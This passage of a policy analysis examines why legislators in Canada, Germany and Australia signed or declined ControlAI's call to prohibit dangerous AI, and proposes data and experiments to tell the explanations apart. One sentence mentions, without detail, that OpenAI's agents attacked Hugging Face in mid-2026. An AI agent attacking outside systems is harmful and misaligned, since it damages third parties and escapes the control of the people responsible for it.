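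Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, has given Canadian politicians a more respectable version of the doubt. CityNews reports that he wanted rules based on the technology "as it exists today" and on what is foreseeable in the near future. He also accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to shape regulation to keep out competitors. Gomez has his own commercial interests, but a legislator could accept his argument without sharing them.

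Doubt about the danger was only one obstacle. Brando Benifei accepted that loss of control was a real threat but looked for remedies short of a prohibition. If campaigners assume that every silent legislator is a sceptic, they may spend their time trying to convince people who already accept the danger.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

Too little campaigning best explains the differences between parliaments, although that judgement relies heavily on the Australian case. The strength of the demand and doubt about the risk better explain why most of the people briefed in Canada did not sign. The existing data cannot show how much each contributed.

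The reasons would be clearer if ControlAI published how many legislators it invited, briefed and asked to sign in each country, and how many of those then signed, with the Bloc's MPs counted separately. If German members signed about as often as individual Canadian legislators after hearing the same case, differences in campaigning would explain most of the gap between the two countries. If 100 Germans attended briefings and only one or two signed, the AI Act or the division of powers would look more important.

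A campaign in another EU country would also help test whether legislators are less likely to sign when they can point to an existing law. Miotti says ControlAI plans to work in all the other G7 countries, including France and Italy, which are both subject to the AI Act. If their legislators signed at Canadian rates, having a law to point to could not matter very much. Hiring one full-time campaigner in Canberra would be an equally useful test, because Australia would then have as much campaigning as Canada without an EU-style AI law.

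A campaign could test how asking for a prohibition instead of binding regulation affects the number of signatures by randomly assigning legislators in the same parliament to receive one text or the other. All of them would need to hear the same briefing first. Campaigners might dislike asking half the legislators for less than the campaign wants.

Doubt and party discipline are harder to tell apart, because both lead to silence and parliamentarians tend to be polite to visitors. Campaigners could survey legislators anonymously after each briefing, asking how likely they think extinction is, whether they support a ban, and whether their party would object if they signed. A legislator who privately supports a ban but fears the party needs different help from one who thinks the danger is imaginary.

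A new count of signatories in Canada would be easier to get. The last detailed one dates from 19 June 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If many of the legislators ControlAI had briefed before the attack signed after it, without another meeting or a change in party policy, doubt about the risk had probably held them back.
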